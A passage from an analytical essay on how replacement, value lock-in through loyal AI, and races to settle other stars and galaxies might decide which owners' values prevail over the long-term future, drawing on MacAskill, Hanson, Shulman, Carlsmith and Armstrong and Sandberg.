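### Two or three replacements in a decade

If K owners each face a yearly chance h of replacement, and a successor fills every vacant position, the expected number of replacement events in T years is

K × h × T.

If five owners were replaced at a rate of 5% a year, there would be 2.5 replacements in 10 years and 75 in 300 years. At 2% a year, the rate in the earlier examples, there would be 1 replacement in 10 years and 30 in 300 years.

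The Reich lasted 12 years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of ending of about 8%. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, which corresponds to about 1%. These rates are only illustrations, and those for companies and individual rulers could differ from both.

Replacement favours owners that are good at staying in place, but two or three replacements are too few for this to have much effect. Suppose one of five owners has a strategy that halves its yearly risk of being replaced, and each successor copies the strategy of a randomly chosen survivor. After three replacements, two or more owners have the safer strategy 39% of the time, and no owner has it 24% of the time. If the strategy made no difference to survival, those figures would be 28% and 40%. The outcome of a single decade would therefore be weak evidence about which strategy was better.

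After 300 years and 75 replacements, all five owners almost always have the same strategy. It is the strategy that halves the risk 52% of the time, compared with 20% for a strategy that makes no difference. The safer strategy often fails to spread because, with so few owners, one early misfortune can eliminate it.

Replacements might also come faster than in the past. Finnveden and colleagues point out that social processes and technological progress cause most wars and shifts of power, and that AI could speed up both. If h rose tenfold, from 5% a year to 50%, five owners would go through 25 replacements in a decade. But each owner would have less than a 1% chance of keeping its position for the whole decade, so all five would have a strong reason to seek lock-in quickly.

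### How early lock-in could come

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that lock-in could begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it is probably already achievable.

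Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and the chance halves in each later period even though the periods get longer. It then has an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10% per period, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall.

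If lock-in happened within a few years of the start of the boom, there would be time for only a few doublings. The table shows the case of an owner that starts with 10% of the total.

| Lock-in after | Doubling time | Doublings completed | Final share if it grows 5% faster than rivals | Final share if it grows twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 | 11% | 32% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 5 | 12% | 61% |
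| 10 years | 2 years | 5 | 12% | 61% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 10 | 14% | 91% |
| Never | either | 13 (limit on Earth) | 15% | 97% |

Small growth advantages hardly matter in any row. A large advantage, such as that of an owner who reinvests everything while rivals reinvest half, matters much less if lock-in comes early.

The first five years after AGI could contain fewer doublings than the table suggests, because industry would first have to change its mix of products. In Binder's model of that change, energy output doubles about one and a half times in five years. But if growth accelerated as in *The Industrial Explosion*, starting from a one-year doubling time, five years would be enough for eight doublings.

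Lock-in could also come at an unpredictable time. Finnveden and colleagues note that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years. An economy that doubles every 1.2 years would then have about a 72% chance of completing 13 doublings before lock-in, while one growing at 3% a year would complete only about two on average. In either economy, if each of five owners has a 5% chance of being replaced each year, there would be an average of 0.25 replacements a year, or 12.5 before lock-in.

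MacAskill expects the uncertainty about the future's value, measured as a variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. MacAskill doesn't estimate a yearly chance of lock-in, but if the whole fall came from a one-in-three chance of complete lock-in, that chance would average about 0.5% a year. It would probably not be spread evenly, because MacAskill expects AGI to bring many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, which is also when most of the doublings would happen.

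A country could gain the means to exclude rivals before the doublings in space begin. In Forethought's podcast of 10 November 2026, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could use its lead in rockets to keep other countries out of space. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Parrack expects the country to develop the ability to exclude rivals but refrain from using it.

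### Permanent owners who still compete

Loyal AI could keep every owner in place indefinitely without fixing their relative shares. MacAskill points out that individual countries could lock in their own constitutions even if no country dominated the world. These countries would no longer face coups or successions, but their economies would keep doubling. A country that reinvested half of its output would still lose ground to one that reinvested everything, and its values would last unchanged while it controlled a shrinking share of the total.

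Competition of this kind is the main reason lock-in might fail. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, describes lock-in as one of the two weakest points in a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks technology could remove many sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their own societies, but it seems less likely to stop societies from attacking each other.

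Karnofsky sees several ways attacks might still end. The first developer of advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to centuries of progress and take over. The major powers could divide the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements could prove easier to defend than to attack. If none of this happened, the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings might populate most of the galaxy. That outcome would also be fairly predictable, but it would result from selection.

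In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives a similar list: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, people can choose their own future only if at least one exists. If each had a 50% chance of existing when those before it on the list do not, competition would have at least a one-in-eight chance of deciding the future.

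A strong advantage for defenders would prevent conquest, but it would not stop a neighbour from building faster on its own territory. This advantage would fix each owner's share only once the owners had divided all the resources they could reach.

Assadi also explains why a boom might produce little selection even without lock-in. When technology changes quickly, a practice that works well at one stage may be useless at the next, so no practice has time to become dominant. Suppose one of two owners grows 20% faster for three doublings and gains a lead of 0.6 of a doubling. If each new stage gives the same advantage to one of them at random, the typical lead after four stages is 0.6 × √4, or 1.2 doublings. If one owner had kept the advantage throughout, its lead would be 2.4 doublings. Selection could become more effective once technology stopped changing, but by then lock-in might have ended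 the competition.

Owners could also agree to stop competing. MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AI to uphold a treaty, and let each other verify this. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a single country could use AI to bind itself irrevocably, for example to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would greatly harm it.

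Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some deals, like insurance, are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose two equal owners know that one of them will grow 20% faster, but not which. After 13 doublings, each has an even chance of holding 83% or 17% of the total. An owner who values each extra unit of resources less than the last would prefer a fixed 50%, while one who values every unit equally would be indifferent.

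### Doubts that AI values would stay fixed

Hanson disputes the case for lock-in on two grounds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. First, an immortal mind need not have stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever in principle, but it changes and decays. Second, immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world, and Hanson doubts that one AI system could quickly become powerful enough to do so. Even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

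Firms and nations are a fairly weak comparison for AI institutions, because they consist of people who age, leave and change their minds. A reader of the review adds that firms themselves grow old, since founders leave and bureaucracy builds up. Software is a better comparison. A computer can run a 30-year-old program exactly as it first ran, but people usually rewrite programs because the world has changed. An AI institution that kept adapting would face the same pressure to be rewritten, while one that did not adapt could keep its values but fall behind its rivals.

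Finnveden and colleagues accept part of this. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift in an AI system's goals. They find it especially hard to handle changes in the concepts that define a goal. For instance, an institution founded to protect democracy would have to decide what "democracy" meant in a society of copied minds.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise other countries that its AI would never help override their sovereignty. An AI system that kept the promise might still help build a successor that broke it. The paper considers it difficult to steer even one AI system's behaviour reliably, and presumably harder over many generations. Locking in a system's goals would also conflict with the common safety measure of keeping the ability to change them if something goes wrong.

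If a permanent institution's values did drift, the effect would resemble a replacement event, since its resources would begin to serve different aims. The changes would be random and selection would play little part, unless some kinds of drift made institutions grow faster or last longer.

Competition makes drift harder to prevent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could use slow, heavily checked AI because it could ban anything faster. Owners with rivals would grow more slowly if they did the same, so they would have to choose between preserving their values and preserving their share, at least until one of them became dominant or they all agreed to the same checks.

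### How much control lock-in would need

Carlsmith questions whether anyone could suppress competition thoroughly enough. An institution that tried would have to prepare for unexpected changes outside it and for conflicts within it, because selection can operate at many levels at once. For example, departments could compete for budgets, and ideas for followers. The institution might also have to limit other people's growth, technology and settlement of space. Carlsmith worries that this could lead to totalitarian rule, or to a society that no longer explores or learns. Even so, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over owners that value growth for its own sake.

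Finnveden and colleagues reply in effect that a dominant institution could leave most of life alone. It would mainly have to stop others from building weapons that could destroy or overpower it, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. With loyal AI in all the essential jobs, it could probably tolerate dissent, and it could let people vote to change its policies if its founders had allowed for that.

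MacAskill would also like some central control, but for the opposite purpose. In the passages Hanson quotes, MacAskill recommends international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and he wants to preserve a variety of values while people work out what they want. This would mean locking in a few institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson considers that dangerous because any body strong enough to limit competition between nations could also impose its own values on them. Competition may make values converge in the long run, but Hanson expects them to converge much faster under such central powers.

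## Settling other stars

Once owners use all of the Sun's energy, they can keep growing only by settling other stars. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion of them. An economy that used every one would be about 37 doublings beyond one that used only the Sun, and 81 beyond today's. Over 81 doublings, an owner could go from a 10% share to 90% by growing only 8% faster than its rivals.

That calculation assumes that an owner's resources grow in proportion to what it already has. Between stars, travel time limits growth, and no amount of resources lets an owner travel faster than light.

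### Why exponential growth stops

Settlers who leave the Sun at speed v are all within a distance vt of it after t years, so the volume they have reached is at most

(4/3)π(vt)³.

This volume doubles each time the elapsed time grows by 26%, so each doubling takes longer than the last. After 1,000 years, the settled volume can grow by no more than 0.3% a year, and after a million years by no more than 0.0003%. Industry around a new star might still double every year until it used all the star's light, but its owner would then have to wait for ships to reach the next star. The galaxy is a thin disk, so growth slows further once settlers have filled its thickness and can spread in only two dimensions.

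Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that fairly slow ships could settle the galaxy's disk in 50 million to a billion years. If an owner's position changed hands once every 50 years on average, it would change hands at least a million times before settlers filled the galaxy. Unless lock-in came first, these replacements would probably affect whose aims prevailed far more than differences in growth would.

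Most other galaxies are out of reach because the expansion of space is accelerating. Light that leaves here today will never reach a galaxy beyond the cosmic event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), this horizon lies at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

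Ships are slower than light, so they can reach even fewer. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how far probes could get if they left now.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest reach, in billions of light years | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

The fastest probes could reach about 2.4% of the 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. Settling all of those would add at most 32 doublings.

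The number of rounds of selection depends on how many hops settlers make, not on the 37 or 32 doublings. In each hop, settlers reach a star, build an industry there and launch the next ships, which gives a faster method one chance to get ahead. A journey of 50,000 light years takes 10,000 hops of 5 light years, 100 hops of 500, or a single hop if the ship flies straight there, even though the galaxy holds the same number of stars in all three cases.

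### Hanson's race to the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what a very large number of hops would do. The paper was meant to help explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, but its argument applies equally to settlers from Earth. Hanson assumes that

- settlers send out "seeds", craft that can build an industry from local materials, to "oases" such as stars,
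- whoever lands first keeps the oasis, since it is hard to enforce property rights over empty stars against craft that travel at a large fraction of light speed,
- settlements act independently, and their values differ or can come to differ,
- technology has stopped improving,
- the process continues for many hops.

A settlement that has grown for a time s has resources R(s). If each seed costs C, and settlers have to launch A seeds for one to survive the trip, then the expected number of surviving seeds is

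G = R(s) / (C × A).

If G is 2 for settlements at the frontier, their descendants multiply while keeping up with it. Some of them could give up some of this growth to spread faster, either by launching fewer seeds earlier or by aiming farther. They would take the next oases first, leaving slower settlers behind the frontier regardless of their values. This continues until G falls to 1, when each settlement launches many seeds and on average only one survives to found another.

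For example, if a settlement grows for 50 years and then sends seeds 50 light years at half the speed of light, the trip takes another 100 years and the frontier advances at 50/150, or 33%, of light speed. A rival that sends its seeds after 45 years advances at 34.5%. If the rival can still launch enough seeds for one to survive, its descendants will eventually occupy the frontier.

Hanson infers from this how frontier settlers would behave. They would devote a great deal of their resources to making seeds tougher. If a plain seed has a one in a trillion chance of surviving a trip and the risk is constant along the way, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has a one in a million chance of surviving the same trip, and doubling the distance again raises the chance to one in a thousand. Settlers would not launch until growth at their oasis had begun to slow. Those who fell behind would try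 to catch up rather than stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Settlers would exhaust whatever allowed fast growth and ignore the rest, perhaps including most starlight.

Hanson's later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the analysis needs "enough" generations of settlers but gives no number. The earlier comparison of strategy and luck can provide a rough one. Suppose a better method gains 1% of a hop's duration on its rival each hop, while luck typically moves the gap between them by 10% of a hop's duration. The total gain from the method matches the typical total effect of luck after (10/1)², or 100 hops. The worse method is still ahead 44% of the time after two hops, but has essentially no chance of being ahead after 10,000.

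Over thousands of hops, an owner's share of the first ships would therefore hardly matter at the frontier. An owner with a thousandth of those ships could end up with the whole frontier if it survived the early hops and had the fastest methods.

Hanson points out that selection only weakly opposes settlers who leave a few people or machines behind at each stop, and those left behind could develop and defend the oasis. Long afterwards, each group's control of the region behind the frontier would depend on its share of the frontier when the frontier passed through, multiplied by the fraction of its stops at which it left someone. If one group made 90% of the stops and left settlers at 1% of them, while a slower group made 10% of the stops and left settlers at half of them, the slower group would hold 85% of the settled oases.

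Hanson gives the whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in 2012 that selection would have little chance to work in our universe. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations, one that wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another, the "Locusts", that wants only to expand as fast as possible. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* notes that the first civilization should expand almost as fast as the Locusts by postponing its own aims, like the patient owners described earlier.

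Carrying those aims would barely slow a probe. It already needs an AI system and a huge store of technical knowledge, and a few more instructions would hardly add to its mass. Shulman suggests they might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the other civilization would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at close to light speed, which would matter far less than collisions and delays.

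The reachable universe extends only some billions of light years, so the race to settle it would end before this tiny handicap could become decisive, as it would over an infinite distance. Hanson's model also assumes that settlers' values vary, but with the error-correcting copies described earlier, values would mutate far less than genes do.

Shulman's last point concerns the burning itself. Sacrificing resources for speed makes most sense early on, when most of the universe is still unclaimed, and a patient civilization would do it then too. A small model shows how this works. Two owners each hold half a galaxy and compete for V new galaxies by burning what they have. Each wins a share of the new territory equal to its share of the total burning. The locust burns everything. The other owner values old and new territory equally, so it chooses the amount a that maximizes

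(0.5 − a) + V × a/(a + 0.5).

If only one new galaxy is at stake, this owner does best by burning 41% of its holdings, and it wins 29% of the new galaxy. If two or more are at stake, it does best by burning everything, as the locust does, and the two split the new galaxies equally. In this model, valuing something besides expansion is a disadvantage only near the end of the race.

If Shulman is right, values would make little difference to the speed of settlement, and final shares would mostly reflect who launched, when, and in which directions. That conclusion depends on great patience, and Assadi considers it uncertain whether people would give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future, although an owner could program its probes to be that patient before launch.

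### One launch for every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan would remove most of the hops. The swarm around the Sun would power magnetic launchers that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg see no need for the probes to stop along the way, because once a probe is coasting between galaxies, a longer trip mainly means a longer wait.

Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself and a rocket to slow down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the machine weighs 30 grams. They note that an acorn weighing as little as one gram can grow into an oak tree, which runs on sunlight and makes more acorns. In the version that uses the most energy, owners launch 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes at 80% of light speed, two for each galaxy. Including losses in the equipment, this takes only six hours of the Sun's output. The machines that arrive build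 their own swarms and launch probes at the stars around them, so they can reach nearly every star in two or three hops.

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that Hanson's form of evolution would have far less opportunity to shift values towards expansion for its own sake, because so few generations would separate the original owners from their last descendants.

A small starting share would hardly hinder such a launch, since an owner with 1% of the Sun's energy could complete it in 25 days. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launch would take 11,400 years with all of the Sun's energy and about 1.1 million years with 1% of it, which is still short compared with flights lasting billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg add that small groups might launch on their own, and that a dominant group determined to stop them might have to reach most of the universe first.

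Hanson's 2008 chapter explicitly assumes that no seed can make a fast and reliable voyage of a million light years. Whether that is true depends largely on dust. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the number of probes that owners have to launch for one to arrive as

R = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous particles. For the fastest probes on the longest trips, R is about 31. If dangerous dust were ten times as dense, R would be 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or several hundred trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that reaching beyond our local group of galaxies would then become problematic.

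They also assume that a coasting probe has a cross-section of only one square centimetre. At the density of water, a 15-tonne fusion rocket that narrow would be 150 kilometres long. A wider rocket would need good shielding. Because losses rise exponentially with distance, owners who couldn't shield their rockets well enough would have to make shorter flights with more stops, which would bring back Hanson's race.

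### What a 1% speed advantage is worth

A small advantage in speed can mean almost nothing or almost everything, depending on whether owners aim at the same stars.

If owners expand in separate directions, each within its own portion of the sky, their final shares depend almost entirely on how the sky was first divided. An owner that travels 1% faster reaches 1.01³ times as much volume, a gain of about 3%. If it started with 10% of the sky, it ends up with 10.3%. The gain is somewhat larger over intergalactic distances, because cosmic expansion reduces the reach of slower probes more. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, travelling 1% faster brings about 4% more galaxies within reach at speeds between 50% and 80% of light speed, and about 8% more between 80% and 99%. Even the 8% gain raises the owner's share only to 10.7%.

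Suppose all owners start at the same time and aim at the same targets, and the first to reach each target keeps it. The table shows how far ahead a probe would be if it were 1% faster than a rival travelling at half the speed of light.

| Distance to target | Rival's journey | Faster probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 10 weeks |
| 50 light years | 100 years | 1 year |
| 50,000 light years (across much of the galaxy) | 100,000 years | 990 years |
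| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years | 50,000 years |

If luck typically changes the gap between two arrivals by 0.5% of the journey time, the faster probe arrives first about 98% of the time. Because the second to arrive gets nothing, an owner could go from a small share to nearly everything in a single race. Its starting share matters only if it is too small to pay for the probes. On Earth, the owner would need a lead of more than six doublings to go from 10% to 90%, because slower rivals keep whatever they build.

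A head start matters less than having faster probes. If the slower owner launches a year early, it wins only the couple of thousand stars within about 50 light years. With a century's lead, it wins everything within about 5,000 light years but loses the rest of the galaxy. Owners with slow probes would therefore have time to copy a better design, launch late and still overtake earlier probes. But if everyone eventually reached the same top speed, the launch date would determine who arrived first, and a lead of a few years could be enough to win almost every target.

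Rich owners could also launch faster probes. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula, making their fusion probe 1% faster would take about 37% more launch energy, mostly because it would need more fuel for braking. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed with antimatter rockets would take about 27 times as much energy, though the whole programme would still use less than three days of the Sun's output, leaving aside extra losses to dust. Going on to 99.99% would shorten the journey by only 0.09%. More speed is of little use once the lead it gives is smaller than the usual effect of luck.

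This weakens the case that a race would burn up most of the universe. The case would be stronger if owners could win more targets by sending more ships or armed escorts, since the returns on those might shrink more slowly. It would also be stronger if long flights failed and ships could burn another star for speed at every stop.

Nothing physical keeps an owner's probes within its own part of the sky, so confining owners to separate directions would probably require an enforceable agreement, such as the AI-backed treaties discussed earlier.

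### Owners who value expansion itself

Carlsmith's galaxy-burning expansionist is a "locust", his term for an owner that values growth and consuming resources for their own sake. Two owners with other aims, such as making paperclips, would both gain from a deal to slow a wasteful race. A locust has no reason to make that deal, because it wants to burn the resources. If it also likes building weapons, it has no reason to agree to slow an arms race either. Other owners would have to outrun it, defend themselves against it or prevent it from launching.

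Carlsmith suspects that competition pushes owners toward becoming locusts even if none start out that way, because an owner that comes to value growth for itself gains a small advantage over one that sees growth as a means. But a small advantage adds up only over many hops. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, locusts would have a large effect only if they already held power at launch or won a single race for shared targets.

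*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* distinguishes selection within a civilization from selection between civilizations. Its author expects selection within a civilization to matter far more, because there is more room for it, unless values lock in early. If long flights are possible, most of that selection must happen before launch, on Earth and around the Sun, because only two or three hops come after it. Starting shares and growth advantages in those earlier contests would then determine which values spread.

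In a discussion of the essay, its author describes how this could happen. "Pure grabbers" want to expand regardless of what they must sacrifice, while "safe grabbers" want to expand only in ways they consider safe. If the groups work separately, the pure grabbers are likely to win the race. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer, they slow it down and gradually lose influence within it.

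One commenter thinks a good enough engine could make such differences irrelevant. If a civilization with only a slight interest in expansion can travel at nearly the speed of light, one obsessed with expansion can hardly go faster. Another commenter raises a problem that waiting wouldn't solve. If the only route to the best technology requires computer programs that suffer, an owner that refuses to create suffering would never get that technology, and so might never reach top speed.

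Selection between civilizations depends heavily on timing. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) studies what happens when two expanding civilizations start far apart and eventually meet at a boundary. If we plausibly sighted another civilization, it would almost always limit our own expansion to some extent. If its territory is already visible when we set out, a higher practical speed limit helps us only up to a point. This is presumably because the same limit applies to both sides, and a neighbour expanding at nearly the speed of light is close behind the light that reveals it. In competition between civilizations, an owner's initial share of Earth's resources would matter much less than when its civilization began to expand.

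### Taking a star that someone already holds

Arriving first is decisive only if the first settlers can hold what they take. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed settlement could defend itself with far fewer resources than it would take to send an invasion with a good chance of success.

Invaders are at a disadvantage mainly because they have to stop. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that attackers can use powerful launchers at home but cannot count on finding equipment to slow them down at the other end. They must carry fuel for braking, and the launchers must accelerate that fuel too. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that brakes from 80% of light speed needs a launch mass of 13.6 tonnes to deliver 30 grams. The defender has a whole star's energy and material. A magnetic sail, which would brake by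 pushing against a galaxy's magnetic field, could reduce the invaders' disadvantage if it worked at such speeds.

Destroying a settlement takes much less energy than capturing it, because a projectile doesn't have to slow down. A 15-tonne object at 80% of light speed carries about as much energy as 200,000 megatonnes of TNT. Planets are easy to hit from far away because their orbits are predictable. In an episode on war in space, 80,000 Hours argues that defenders could protect themselves by spreading out and moving at random. An attacker would then have to search a galaxy-sized region for them, and a laser beam wide enough to cover the area would be too weak to do much damage.

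But the best way to collect energy conflicts with the best way to hide. A swarm of collectors has to stay near its star, which everyone can see, and the collectors may be too large and flimsy to dodge attacks. An owner willing to destroy what it couldn't capture might use that threat to demand a larger share, and a more cautious owner would struggle to make the same threat.

If defence is much easier than attack, the shares that owners win by arriving first could last indefinitely, and even a small settlement could safely ignore a much larger neighbour. If attack is easier, the contest continues after every star has an owner, and shares depend on industrial strength and military skill as well as on who arrived first. Assadi considers it unclear whether attack or defence will ultimately have the advantage. In tens of billions of years, cosmic expansion will separate groups of galaxies so completely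 that no ship or weapon can cross between them. Owners in different groups will then be safe from each other, but owners within the same group could still attack each other.
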